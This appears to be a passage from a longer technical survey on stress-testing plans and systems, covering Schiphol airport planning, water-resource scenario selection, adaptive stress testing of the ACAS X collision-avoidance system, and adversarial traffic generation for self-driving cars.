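For Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the leading plans do perform best in different futures. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010) compared two 30-year plans for the airport. Under the fixed plan, the airport moves up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports between 2015 and 2020 and opens a new runway in 2020, regardless of demand.

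Under the adaptive plan, the airport prepares both measures and waits. If traffic passes 450,000 flights a year, it starts building the runway, which opens five years later. As traffic nears 510,000, it moves flights elsewhere. It also limits flights if the area affected by noise grows by 20%.

Kwakkel and colleagues ran both plans in 40 combinations of conditions, each with 50 random paths for demand. The adaptive plan had less extreme outcomes on most measures. After 30 years, the noisy area covered between 6.7 and 37.8 square kilometres under the adaptive plan and between 2.4 and 44.2 under the fixed one. But the adaptive plan's noise limits could leave more demand unmet, up to about 948,000 flights in total, compared with 540,000 under the fixed plan.

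McPhail and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, from 2012, the better plan depended on the range of demand the scenarios covered. The fixed plan did better when the range was narrow, and the adaptive plan did better when it was wide. This makes sense because if demand stays close to the forecast, a plan built for the forecast has its runway ready on time, and waiting for a trigger only causes delay. If demand could collapse or double, the fixed plan risks building a runway that is unnecessary or too small for the traffic.

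The assumed pattern of demand growth can matter in the same way. For the 2010 study, Kwakkel and colleagues fitted three statistical distributions to yearly growth at the world's 30 largest airports. The best fit was the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often. They rejected it because it can make demand fall by more than 100%, and used a lognormal distribution, which fits almost as well but has fewer extremes. They could have kept the Cauchy distribution and ruled out the impossible falls. That would have included more of the shocks that an adaptive plan is meant to handle, and would probably have made the adaptive plan look better.

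The 2010 comparison also had two weaknesses that favoured the adaptive plan. Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that real planners would probably revise a fixed plan that was going badly, which the simulated planners could not do. The study also left out costs. Yzer, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic adaptive policies*, later compared costs and benefits for a Schiphol case and still found the adaptive approach better.

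### Whether a scenario set can be neutral

Water researchers call an analysis scenario-neutral if it varies every factor evenly and independently, so that no combination is more likely than another. Testers might hope to avoid favouring any plan this way, but Quinn and colleagues (2020) argue in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* that the analysis still depends on assumptions, because someone has to choose the ranges and treat the factors as unrelated.

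A tester can spread futures evenly in more than one way. Suppose a river's future flow could be anywhere from half to double today's flow. If the tester spreads the futures evenly between 0.5 and 2 times today's flow, a third of them are drier than today. If the tester instead treats halving and doubling as equally large changes and spreads the futures evenly on that scale, half of them are drier.

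Suppose one plan wins by 3 in every drier future and loses by 2 in every wetter one. Its average is better only if more than 40% of the futures are drier. It therefore loses under the first method and wins under the second, even though both methods cover the same range and neither seems biased.

Quinn and colleagues tested the effect of such choices in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of users hold rights to the river's water. They built four groups of futures. One varied conditions evenly around recent history, another followed climate projections, and a third used reconstructions of the climate before modern records. The fourth varied conditions evenly over a range wide enough to include the other three.

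The ranking of users by robustness differed between the groups. According to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the groups also led to sharply different conclusions about who would suffer shortages and which factors planners should monitor.

Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, notes that neighbouring farmers with similar rights can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are and in what threatens them. Averages for a whole basin can hide these differences.

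Quinn and colleagues ranked water users rather than plans, so their results don't directly contradict the lake experiments. But a government would use these rankings to decide whom to help first or which river gauges to pay for. Quinn and colleagues advise running the analysis under several competing views of the future, since nobody knows which is most plausible. A plan that ranks first under all of them is a fairly safe choice. If a different plan ranks first under some of them, the planners at least know which assumption to debate.

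### When the futures also shape the plans

McPhail and colleagues began with a finished list of plans, all designed for one reference future. Planners often use futures to design plans as well as to compare them, in which case the scenario set can determine which plans are on the list.

Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, used an algorithm to search for robust ways to manage the reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin under different groups of climate futures. The resulting designs differed in important ways. Most robustness measures are very sensitive to futures in which the system does badly, so a few unfavourable climate projections can decide the design. Two planners who disagree about whether to trust those projections could therefore recommend different designs.

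In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025) varied the futures, the robustness measure and the method of finding plans all at once, for a possible dam in northern Australia and for Lake Como in Italy. One set of futures covered the 2030s, for which projections are still similar, and the other covered the 2080s, for which they differ widely. Each set had only 15 futures for the dam and nine for Lake Como.

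One method optimised plans for each future separately and then picked the most robust ones, while the other searched for robust plans directly. For the dam, the choice of method made little difference with the 2030s futures and much more with the 2080s futures. At Lake Como, searching directly with the 2080s futures produced plans that were more robust against floods and low water but less robust against shortages downstream.

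The choice of measure could harm a plan more than the choice of futures. One measure, called undesirable deviations, counts only how far the worse results fall short of the median. When the algorithm optimised this measure for the Australian dam, it found operating rules that almost never met the demand for water.

Suppose one rule leaves demand unmet on 5%, 10% and 20% of days in three futures, while another leaves it unmet every day in all three. The second rule gets a perfect score on undesirable deviations because its results are the same in every future. This measure was also one of the three that upset the rankings in the lake experiments.

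### Picking four futures out of thousands

Designing plans for thousands of futures takes a lot of computing, and people can study only a handful closely. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) describes how to pick a few that expose weaknesses in the proposed plans, as the boxes from scenario discovery do, and that also differ from one another. A tester who looked only for weaknesses might pick four versions of the same drought, while one who looked only for differences might include futures in which every plan does well.

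Carlsen and colleagues applied the method to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins in Africa. They introduced the criteria one at a time to see how each changed the selection. They conclude that the method makes the choice systematic and transparent, which helps anyone checking whether a tester picked easy futures. Eker and Kwakkel studied whether choosing futures this way also leads to better plans, using the lake problem.

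They began with 2,500 runs, made up of five random plans in the same 500 futures. They kept the 206 runs in which pollution, income, reliability and the steadiness of the town's releases were all in the worse half of their range. From these they chose the four that differed most in their outcomes, using a formula from Carlsen and colleagues. If $d$ is the distance between two members of a group, the diversity of the group is

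$$D = (1-w)\,\min(d) + w\,\mathrm{mean}(d),$$

and they set $w$ to 0.5. The minimum is there to prevent near-duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 9, the group 0, 0, 9, 9 has an average distance of 6, while 0, 3, 6, 9 has an average of only 5. But the smallest distance is 0 in the first group and 3 in the second, so the second has the higher diversity, 4 compared with 3. Eker and Kwakkel checked every possible group of four, about 73 million in all.

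They then had an algorithm design plans for each of the four futures and, separately, for the default future. After discarding plans with a reliability of 80% or less, they tested the rest in 1,000 new futures. The plans designed for the four selected futures offered a wider variety of compromises than those designed for the default future. Many were also more robust, except on the highest pollution level.

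Selecting the futures carefully seems to have added little. When Eker and Kwakkel repeated the process with four random futures, they got 53 plans, compared with 37 from the selected futures. By one robustness measure, one plan in each group was in the better half on all four outcomes, and by the other measure, two plans in each group were. The selected futures therefore produced a slightly higher share of such plans, but a difference based on one or two plans could easily be luck. They also tried only one random set of futures, and another might have done better or worse.

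So most of the benefit came from designing for several futures instead of one. Random selection may work less well on problems where failures are rare, because four random futures would usually miss them. A search that first keeps only the bad results would be much more likely to include a failure, provided at least one occurred in the original 2,500 runs.

### Training reservoir rules on the right futures

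Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021) ran a larger test of reservoir rules on northern California's water system. They used 97 climate futures and a simulation of three big reservoirs, Shasta, Oroville and Folsom. An algorithm adjusted 34 settings in the operating rules, such as how cautiously to forecast the water from melting snow. The algorithm used about half the futures for training, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

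They sorted the futures by streamflow, snowpack and what they call baseline regret. To find a future's baseline regret, they had the algorithm design rules for that future as if it were known in advance, then measured how much better those rules did than the current ones. A high value means that the current rules do badly and better ones exist. This differs from picking the worst futures, because some of those can't help anyone choose between plans. In the lake problem, for example, a future in which the lake tips whatever the town does is no help in choosing a plan to save it.

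Rules trained on 13 high-regret futures did not differ significantly in performance from rules trained on the full training set of about 50, though with 47 test futures the statistical test could have missed a small difference. The rules trained on the 13 did better than rules trained on 37 low-regret futures, even though those 37 included both wet and dry climates. Finding the 13 futures and training on them took 9,733 hours of computing, compared with 24,500 hours for training on the full set.

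The mix of futures still affected the result. In the wetter test futures, rules trained on high-regret and wet futures together did best, while adding dry, low-regret futures to the training set made performance worse. An agency that is fairly sure its climate will become wetter would therefore choose a different training set from an agency that has no idea how its climate will change, and would get different rules.

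It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from regret, because the set of 13 high-regret futures was also the most diverse of the seven training sets by the formula Eker and Kwakkel used. Cohen and colleagues attribute this diversity partly to a few outliers. They could separate the effects of regret and diversity by comparing high-regret and low-regret sets of equal size and diversity.

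Keeping some futures back for a final test is good practice because a rule can fit the futures it was designed for and do badly in others. But the training and test futures came from the same collection of climate models, so they may share errors.

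## Searching for the likeliest failure: aircraft collision avoidance

The climate futures for California's reservoirs were complete before anyone tested a rule on them. When two aircraft meet, a turn in one second changes which turns matter in the next, so adaptive stress testing builds the future one step at a time. It uses an algorithm that searches for the most probable sequence of events ending in a failure. Breuer and colleagues instead searched for a bank's largest loss among futures within a set limit of implausibility.

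Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) presented the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They tried it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the older system that large airliners in the United States and many other countries must carry.

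*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS and ACAS X differ. TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep flying in a straight line and applies a long list of if-then rules. ACAS X looks up the situation in a table that gives a penalty for each possible instruction, then issues the instruction with the lowest penalty. Its designers computed the table in advance, assigning a large penalty to a collision and small ones to alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction. Here, either system is the plan being tested, and the future is whatever the pilots do on their own.

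### Why random simulation rarely shows a near collision

Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of nearly six million simulated encounters in which ACAS X had a near collision in about one of every 5,700 encounters. At that rate, a tester would need about 17,000 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing one near collision, and many more to see the different ways it can happen. If the probability were one in a billion, as in an example from Katz and colleagues, testers would have to simulate billions of encounters.

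Near collisions are rare because several things usually have to go wrong in a particular order. Random simulation spends nearly all its time on encounters where the aircraft pass safely, and a run that almost ended badly has no influence on the next one.

### Scoring a sequence of events

The simulation advances one second at a time. At each step the search chooses the disturbances, which here are how each pilot turns, climbs and changes speed. A completed run gets the score

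$$G = \sum_t \log p_t + \begin{cases} R & \text{if it ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $t$ under the tester's model, $R$ is a fixed reward for causing a failure, and $d$ is the miss distance, the shortest distance between the aircraft during the encounter. The logarithm of a probability is zero if the event is certain and more negative the less likely it is, so every improbable disturbance lowers the score. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most probable one.

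Suppose one future needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. Both end in a near collision, and everything else in them is certain to happen. Their log-probabilities are

$$3 \ln 0.1 \approx -6.9, \qquad \ln 0.0001 \approx -9.2.$$

The first future scores higher because its overall probability, 0.001, is ten times that of the second. A search for the failure with the fewest unusual events would have picked the second. Without a penalty for improbability, the search could find a failure every time by making one pilot fly straight at the other.

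The miss distance matters because it lets the search compare runs that don't end in a collision. A run in which the aircraft pass 600 feet apart scores better than one in which they pass 5,000 feet apart, and these scores guide the search toward a collision. The database example had no such measure.

The tester has to choose the reward and the units carefully, though. Suppose $R$ is zero and a near collision has a log-probability of −30, so it scores −30. A more ordinary run, with a log-probability of −5, ends with the aircraft 600 feet apart. It scores −605 if the tester measures distance in feet, but about −5.1 in nautical miles, which is higher than the near collision's score. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between $R$ and $-d$ has to be large enough to rank failures above other runs.

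The miss distance is also an imperfect guide. Two aircraft are closer when one is 150 feet directly above the other than when they are 450 feet apart at the same height, but only the second case counts as a near collision.

### Building a tree of futures

Even if there were only ten possible disturbances each second, a 50-second encounter would have $10^{50}$ possible futures. Lee and colleagues explored them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known for its use in programs that play Go. The search keeps a tree of the opening sequences of disturbances it has tried. Each run starts at the root of the tree and at every step takes either a new disturbance or one tried before. When the run reaches a point that is not in the tree, the search adds that point and plays out the remaining seconds at random. It then uses the final score to update the average for every choice along the way,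 and later runs more often follow the choices that scored well.

New disturbances enter slowly, about 25 at a given point after 100 visits, so that each gets several tries. To choose among those already there, the search compares

$$\text{average score} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to that point and $n$ is the number of times the search has tried the disturbance. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 100. Suppose one disturbance has averaged −300 over 50 runs and another has averaged −400 over two. Their bonuses are 28 and 141, which gives totals of −272 and −259, so the search tries the second one again. Without the bonus, it might abandon a promising disturbance after two unlucky runs.

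The FAA supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state could not be read, so the search controlled the simulator's random seed at each second instead of setting the disturbances directly. It returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. The method is easy to apply to other systems because the tester needs little more than a simulator with a settable seed and a way to score each run.

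### What the search found

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions of 100 encounters from a statistical model of American radar data. Both aircraft carried ACAS X and had perfect sensors. The pilots obeyed every instruction, taking five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds to respond to later ones. With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found a near collision in 18 of the 100. It is unclear whether the search missed near collisions in the other 82 or there were none to find. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near collisions.

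Most of the near collisions had several causes. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In others, a pilot turned or descended unusually fast, or manoeuvred the wrong way before obeying ACAS X. Some pilots flew level until the aircraft were about to pass safely, then suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft.

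Lee and colleagues think these sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots get about nearby traffic. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene sooner in such cases, but it would then have issued more unnecessary alerts.

In a further 100 encounters, three aircraft headed for the same point, and the search found near collisions in 25. Some of these exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs, with each aircraft telling the other not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the other two go above and below it. In these encounters all three received conflicting messages, so ACAS X instructed them all to keep the same vertical speed, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation.

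### What the designers learned

The ACAS X team already knew about the coordination flaw and was working on a fix, as was the TCAS team. Lee and colleagues describe no failure that surprised the designers and no change the team made because of a particular search result. They do say their results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

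The rediscovery is still encouraging because nobody had told the search to look for problems with paired messages, so it could presumably have found the flaw even if the designers had overlooked it. But finding a flaw the experts had missed would be much stronger evidence that the method helps with unanticipated risks.

Test flights more clearly changed the design. Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems. Nine months of ordinary flights then led to changes in the traffic warnings and in how the system tracks other aircraft. But the scripted encounters could not have shown three airliners converging on a point, because they had to keep the aircraft safely apart.

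### Searching for failures of the new system only

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know where ACAS X is worse, not just where it fails. One approach would be to search for ACAS X failures and replay each of them with TCAS, but many would be hopeless situations in which both fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, built the branch comparison into the search instead. They ran the same encounter in two simulators at once, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave the pair a single score:

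$$G = \sum_t \left(\log p_t + \log p'_t\right) + F - F'.$$

$F$ is $R$ if ACAS X has a near collision and $-d$ otherwise. $F'$ is defined the same way for TCAS, and each simulator has its own log-probability. The score is high only when ACAS X fails, TCAS keeps the aircraft well apart, and both sequences of events are reasonably likely.

Both simulators get the same seeds. The search sets a new seed every second, so a skipped draw in one simulator can't shift the draws for the rest of the encounter. In Buffalo and colleagues' infection example, a skipped draw did shift the later ones. The pilots' paths still diverge, as they should, once the two systems give different instructions.

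Lee and colleagues also penalised futures in which a pilot accelerated hard against an instruction, because the ACAS X team already knew about these and wanted to see other failures. This is a sensible way to use a list of anticipated risks, since it keeps the search from wasting time on them.

They searched 2,700 encounters. Each search took three hours on one processor, or about 11 months of processor time in all, and returned the ten best-scoring futures. In the 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues added a search in the opposite direction, for futures in which TCAS fails and ACAS X does not.

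| System that fails | System that copes | Near collisions found | Starting situations they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Many of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS. This helped it issue about half as many alerts in one large set of simulations, but it leaves less time to stop a fast climb. In one future, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told them to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened the same instructions, which now brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no instruction and the aircraft passed safely.

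TCAS tended to fail by reversing its instructions at a bad moment. In one future, the aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same height, and TCAS issued its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude. Obeying these instructions brought the aircraft closer, so TCAS reversed the instructions. The pilots' delay led to a second crossing and then a third, which ended in a near collision. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and did not change its instructions.

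The search found 39% more near collisions for TCAS than for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues find reassuring because random simulation also favours ACAS X. Counting starting situations is probably a better guide, because several futures from one start may be nearly identical. But if the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would still occur about 5% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from large sets of simulated encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The search is more useful for showing which encounters got worse even though the average improved.

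The combined score can also rank a harmless difference between the two systems above a near collision. Suppose ACAS X keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart and TCAS keeps them 5,000 feet apart. Leaving out the probabilities, this difference scores 4,400. A near collision under ACAS X, with TCAS keeping the aircraft 600 feet apart, scores $R + 600$, so it ranks higher only if $R$ is more than 3,800.

### Finding the same failure again

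Searching for the most likely failure provides little incentive to find other kinds. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested simulated cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. The standard search returned 25 failures. In all of them, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped, so better driving could not have prevented them.

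Corso and colleagues then rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from those already found. With the same number of runs, it returned 15 of the original kind, four in which the front car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car got too close to the first. They measured difference by the average distance between matching points on two paths, which describes where things happened but not why. By this measure, a pedestrian walking into a stopped car from the left is very different from one walking into it from the right, which may be why most of the failures were still of the original kind.

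In another experiment, they rewarded the search only for collisions in which the car had broken safe-driving rules. Every collision the search then found involved some improper driving by the car. This excludes collisions in which the car was blameless, but it also makes the search depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the rules.

Testers can also find more kinds of failure by starting from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did with their 100 encounters. *Dynasto* (2026) tests driving software with a learned adversary and groups similar failures into clusters. Searching over the starting conditions as well revealed about 22% more clusters. A genetic algorithm was not significantly better than random choice at picking those conditions, so testers can get much of the benefit without one.

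The same problem appears in tests of AI models. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) warns that two failing scenes may differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for weaknesses in language models, therefore aims to find many distinct kinds of failure, with enough examples of each to show a pattern.

A search can find failures at least as varied as those found by random testing. *STELLAR* (2026) tested language-model applications with a search that found failures in up to 98% of the clusters for GPT-5-Chat, the highest share of any method. Random testing was sometimes competitive on weaker models, where failures are easy to trigger. A later paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), modified the search to seek variety. This generally made the failures more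 varied, but the original version was still better at finding as many as possible. A team that wants to repair a system would probably accept finding fewer failures if they were of more kinds.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Which failure is most likely depends on the tester's model of disturbances. In the earlier example, a sequence of three events, each with a probability of 0.1, was more likely than a single event with a probability of 0.0001. If the true probability of each of the three is 0.04, the sequence has a probability of 0.000064, and the single event is more likely.

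Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances are independent from one second to the next, which can make a lasting problem look almost impossible. Suppose a pilot has a 0.1 chance of being distracted in any given second. If the seconds are independent, a ten-second distraction has a probability of one in ten billion. If a distracted pilot instead has a 0.9 chance of staying distracted each second, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or about 4%. A tester can correct this by making the simulator track whether the pilot is distracted, but only if they anticipate the problem.

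The choice of units can affect the ranking. Climb rates vary continuously, so $p_t$ is a probability density, and switching from feet per second to feet per minute divides it by 60. This lowers the score by 4.1 for each second the run lasts. A run stops at a near collision, so the change favours failures that happen early.

Some accidents fall outside the model. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instructions that conflicted with TCAS. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obeyed their collision avoidance system after their delay, so the search could not have produced that accident. All the simulated aircraft also carried the same system. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, although TCAS performed as intended, and Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to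 extend ACAS X to helicopters.

The designers had also spent 15 months tuning ACAS X against simulated encounters. If their encounter model has the same errors as the model used in the search, the tuning and the test will miss the same failures. This is a good reason to run the search with a second model, perhaps one that includes noisy sensors and pilots who don't follow advisories.

### A likely failure is not a failure rate

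The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters by choosing pilots' manoeuvres to cause them, so 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) points out that the probability of the likeliest failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher if there are many. If the likeliest failure has a probability of 0.001 and 500 others have a probability of 0.0001 each, the total is 0.051. The limit also holds only if the search has found the likeliest failure, which nobody can guarantee after 2,000 runs.

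Later work on ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, replaced tree search with an adversary, a neural network that learns which disturbances cause trouble. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved the search (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*). Lipkis and Agogino (2023) report that such an adversary caused a failure in 97% of attempts (*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*). That figure depends on the adversary's strength as much as on any weakness in the system, but they also show how to estimate a failure rate by using the adversary to steer random tests and then reweighting the results.

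The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers searching for failures and estimating their probability. Engineers who need a guarantee can use formal verification to prove that no failure is possible under stated assumptions. In principle, it could determine whether the 82 encounters without a near collision were safe. But Lee and colleagues note that formal verification is hard to apply to a system as complex as ACAS X, so researchers have applied it to core parts of the system, generally with simpler models of aircraft and pilots.

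## Generating dangerous traffic for self-driving cars

The search for aircraft near collisions could not show how often ACAS X fails, but anyone deciding whether to allow self-driving cars needs to know how often they crash. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that measuring this by driving the cars on public roads and counting crashes would take millions or even billions of miles. They concluded that developers would need other ways to show that their cars are safe.

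### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Let $R$ be the chance of getting through one mile without a death at that rate. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does at least this well, it would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

miles without a death. The same calculation gave 299 draws for the corrupt backup. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

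Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to match the human rate | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
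| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over that distance. Even if Google's cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, there would have been an 87% chance of no deaths.

A larger fleet would finish sooner. On the same schedule, 5,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in three months and 11 billion in about ten years. But this puts the cars on public roads before the test has shown whether they should be there. A major software update also creates a new plan, and miles driven under the old plan are only indirect evidence about the new one.

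Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests. They warn that even with such methods, some uncertainty about safety will remain when the cars go on sale.

### Steering ordinary traffic

Simulated miles are easy to produce, but nearly all of them are uneventful if the simulated traffic behaves normally. In papers from 2021 and 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles drive normally except at the few moments when a rare manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, could matter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *SG-CADVLM* that the 2021 method speeds up testing by several orders of magnitude and keeps the estimated failure rate unbiased, meaning right on average. The 2023 method trains the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical moments.

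The statistical technique behind this is importance sampling. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of future $s$ in natural traffic and $q(s)$ its probability in the steered traffic. Each failure counts with the weight $p(s)/q(s)$, so the estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(s_i)\,\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)},$$

where $F(s)$ is 1 if the car fails in that future and 0 if it doesn't.

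Suppose a failure has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tester steers the traffic so that it happens in a tenth of the runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If 1,000 runs produce 100 failures, the estimate is $100 \times 0.001 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the natural probability. The typical error is about 9.5% of the estimate. A test with unsteered traffic would need about 1.1 million runs to be as precise, so steering makes this test about 1,100 times faster.

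The tester has to steer at only a few moments in each run because the weights multiply. Say a driver has two options at some moment, with natural probabilities of 75% and 25%, and the tester makes them equally likely. The weight is 1.5 for the first option and 0.5 for the second. With two such moments, the weight of a run stays between 0.25 and 2.25. With 100, a typical run has a weight below one in a million and a few runs have enormous weights, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes one of those few.

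### Steering towards the wrong danger

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the failures in the last example all come from cut-ins, and the car also fails once in 10,000 runs because its sensors miss debris on the road. The tester didn't think of debris and steers only the cut-ins. The true failure rate is 2 in 10,000, but about 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 runs will include no debris failures and give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000.

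If a debris failure occurs, it has a weight of about 1.1, over a thousand times that of a cut-in failure, and raises the estimate to 12 in 10,000. Discarding that run as an outlier would remove the most useful run in the test, because a failure with a large weight is one that the steering was not aimed at.

The estimate also depends on the model of natural driving. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the true cut-in failure rate is 3 in 10,000, but the test will still estimate 1 in 10,000 however many runs it has. Testers can check the weights by running unsteered traffic until they have counted enough of a more common failure, such as minor crashes, to compare its rate with the steered estimate. This doesn't check the model of natural driving, because the steered and unsteered runs both use it.

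### Maximising danger

Developers who want to improve a car's software may care more about finding failures than about knowing their exact rate. Many generators therefore drop the weights and make the traffic as dangerous as they can, within limits. They resemble adaptive stress testing, but most don't search for the most likely failure.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on recorded traffic to predict each vehicle's next move from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning. Its generator takes the 20 most likely moves for one vehicle near the car under test and picks the one that brings the two vehicles closest together. A second network estimates whether each move would make a crash unavoidable for the tested car, and the generator avoids moves that would.

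*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains another vehicle by trial and error, rewarding it when the tested car is likely to crash. If the situation gets close to the point where braking and swerving can't prevent a collision, the vehicle is instead rewarded for making the collision avoidable again. This limit is based on physics, so the vehicle does not have to resemble a recorded driver.

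*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generates dangerous traffic by changing how a scene begins rather than how the vehicles drive. Its generator, AdvScene, chooses an extra vehicle's starting position, its speed and where it is going. Ordinary driving programs then control all the traffic. Recorded scenes often make poor starting points. In a dataset from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, the car at the centre of the scene never moved in 20% of the recordings, and 30% of the opening frames had no other road user within 10 metres.

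### What a collision rate measures

Cui and colleagues report a collision rate of 76.1% on 1,000 scenes from the Waymo data. The tested car followed its recorded path and could not react, so the rate measures how well the generator can hit a car that doesn't evade. A driving program that could react got through 86.5% of the scenes. A rival generator, ADV-BMT, caused collisions in 91.5% of scenes, but the program got through only 32.4% of its scenes.

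Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions were unavoidable. That is plausible, but one program's crash doesn't prove that a better driver would have crashed too. In the scenes that the program survived, a collision was certainly avoidable. The 13.5% of SaFeR's scenes in which it crashed are a mixture of unavoidable collisions and mistakes by the program, and a developer would most want to study the mistakes.

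*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a car against hostile traffic and adds to its library the encounters that the car managed to avoid. Each of these is known to be avoidable because the library includes an example of how to avoid it. But this rule leaves out avoidable encounters that the car has not yet learned to handle.

ScenePilot caused a collision in 89.3% of runs, averaged over three driving programs and eight kinds of traffic situation, compared with 83.1% for the best of seven earlier generators. However, the three programs received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, how fast it was turning, and whether a vehicle was in front. A program with only these inputs cannot detect a car approaching from the side, even if braking in time would be physically easy.

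Ruan and colleagues also tested a wider range of driving systems, including some that use much more information, on 100 left turns across traffic. They generated the turns against Autopilot, a controller built into their simulator, and compared the results with those from KING, an earlier generator.

| Driving system | Collisions with KING | Collisions with ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
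| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% |
| SAC | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% |

TD3, SAC and PPO are the three programs with four inputs. The same generator's collision rate ranges from 11% to 88% across driving systems, so the rate depends at least as much on the driving system as on the generator. With 100 turns, the difference between 11% and 9% could be chance, but ScenePilot's 15 collisions for AIM-BEV, compared with none for KING, are clear evidence that ScenePilot found something KING missed.

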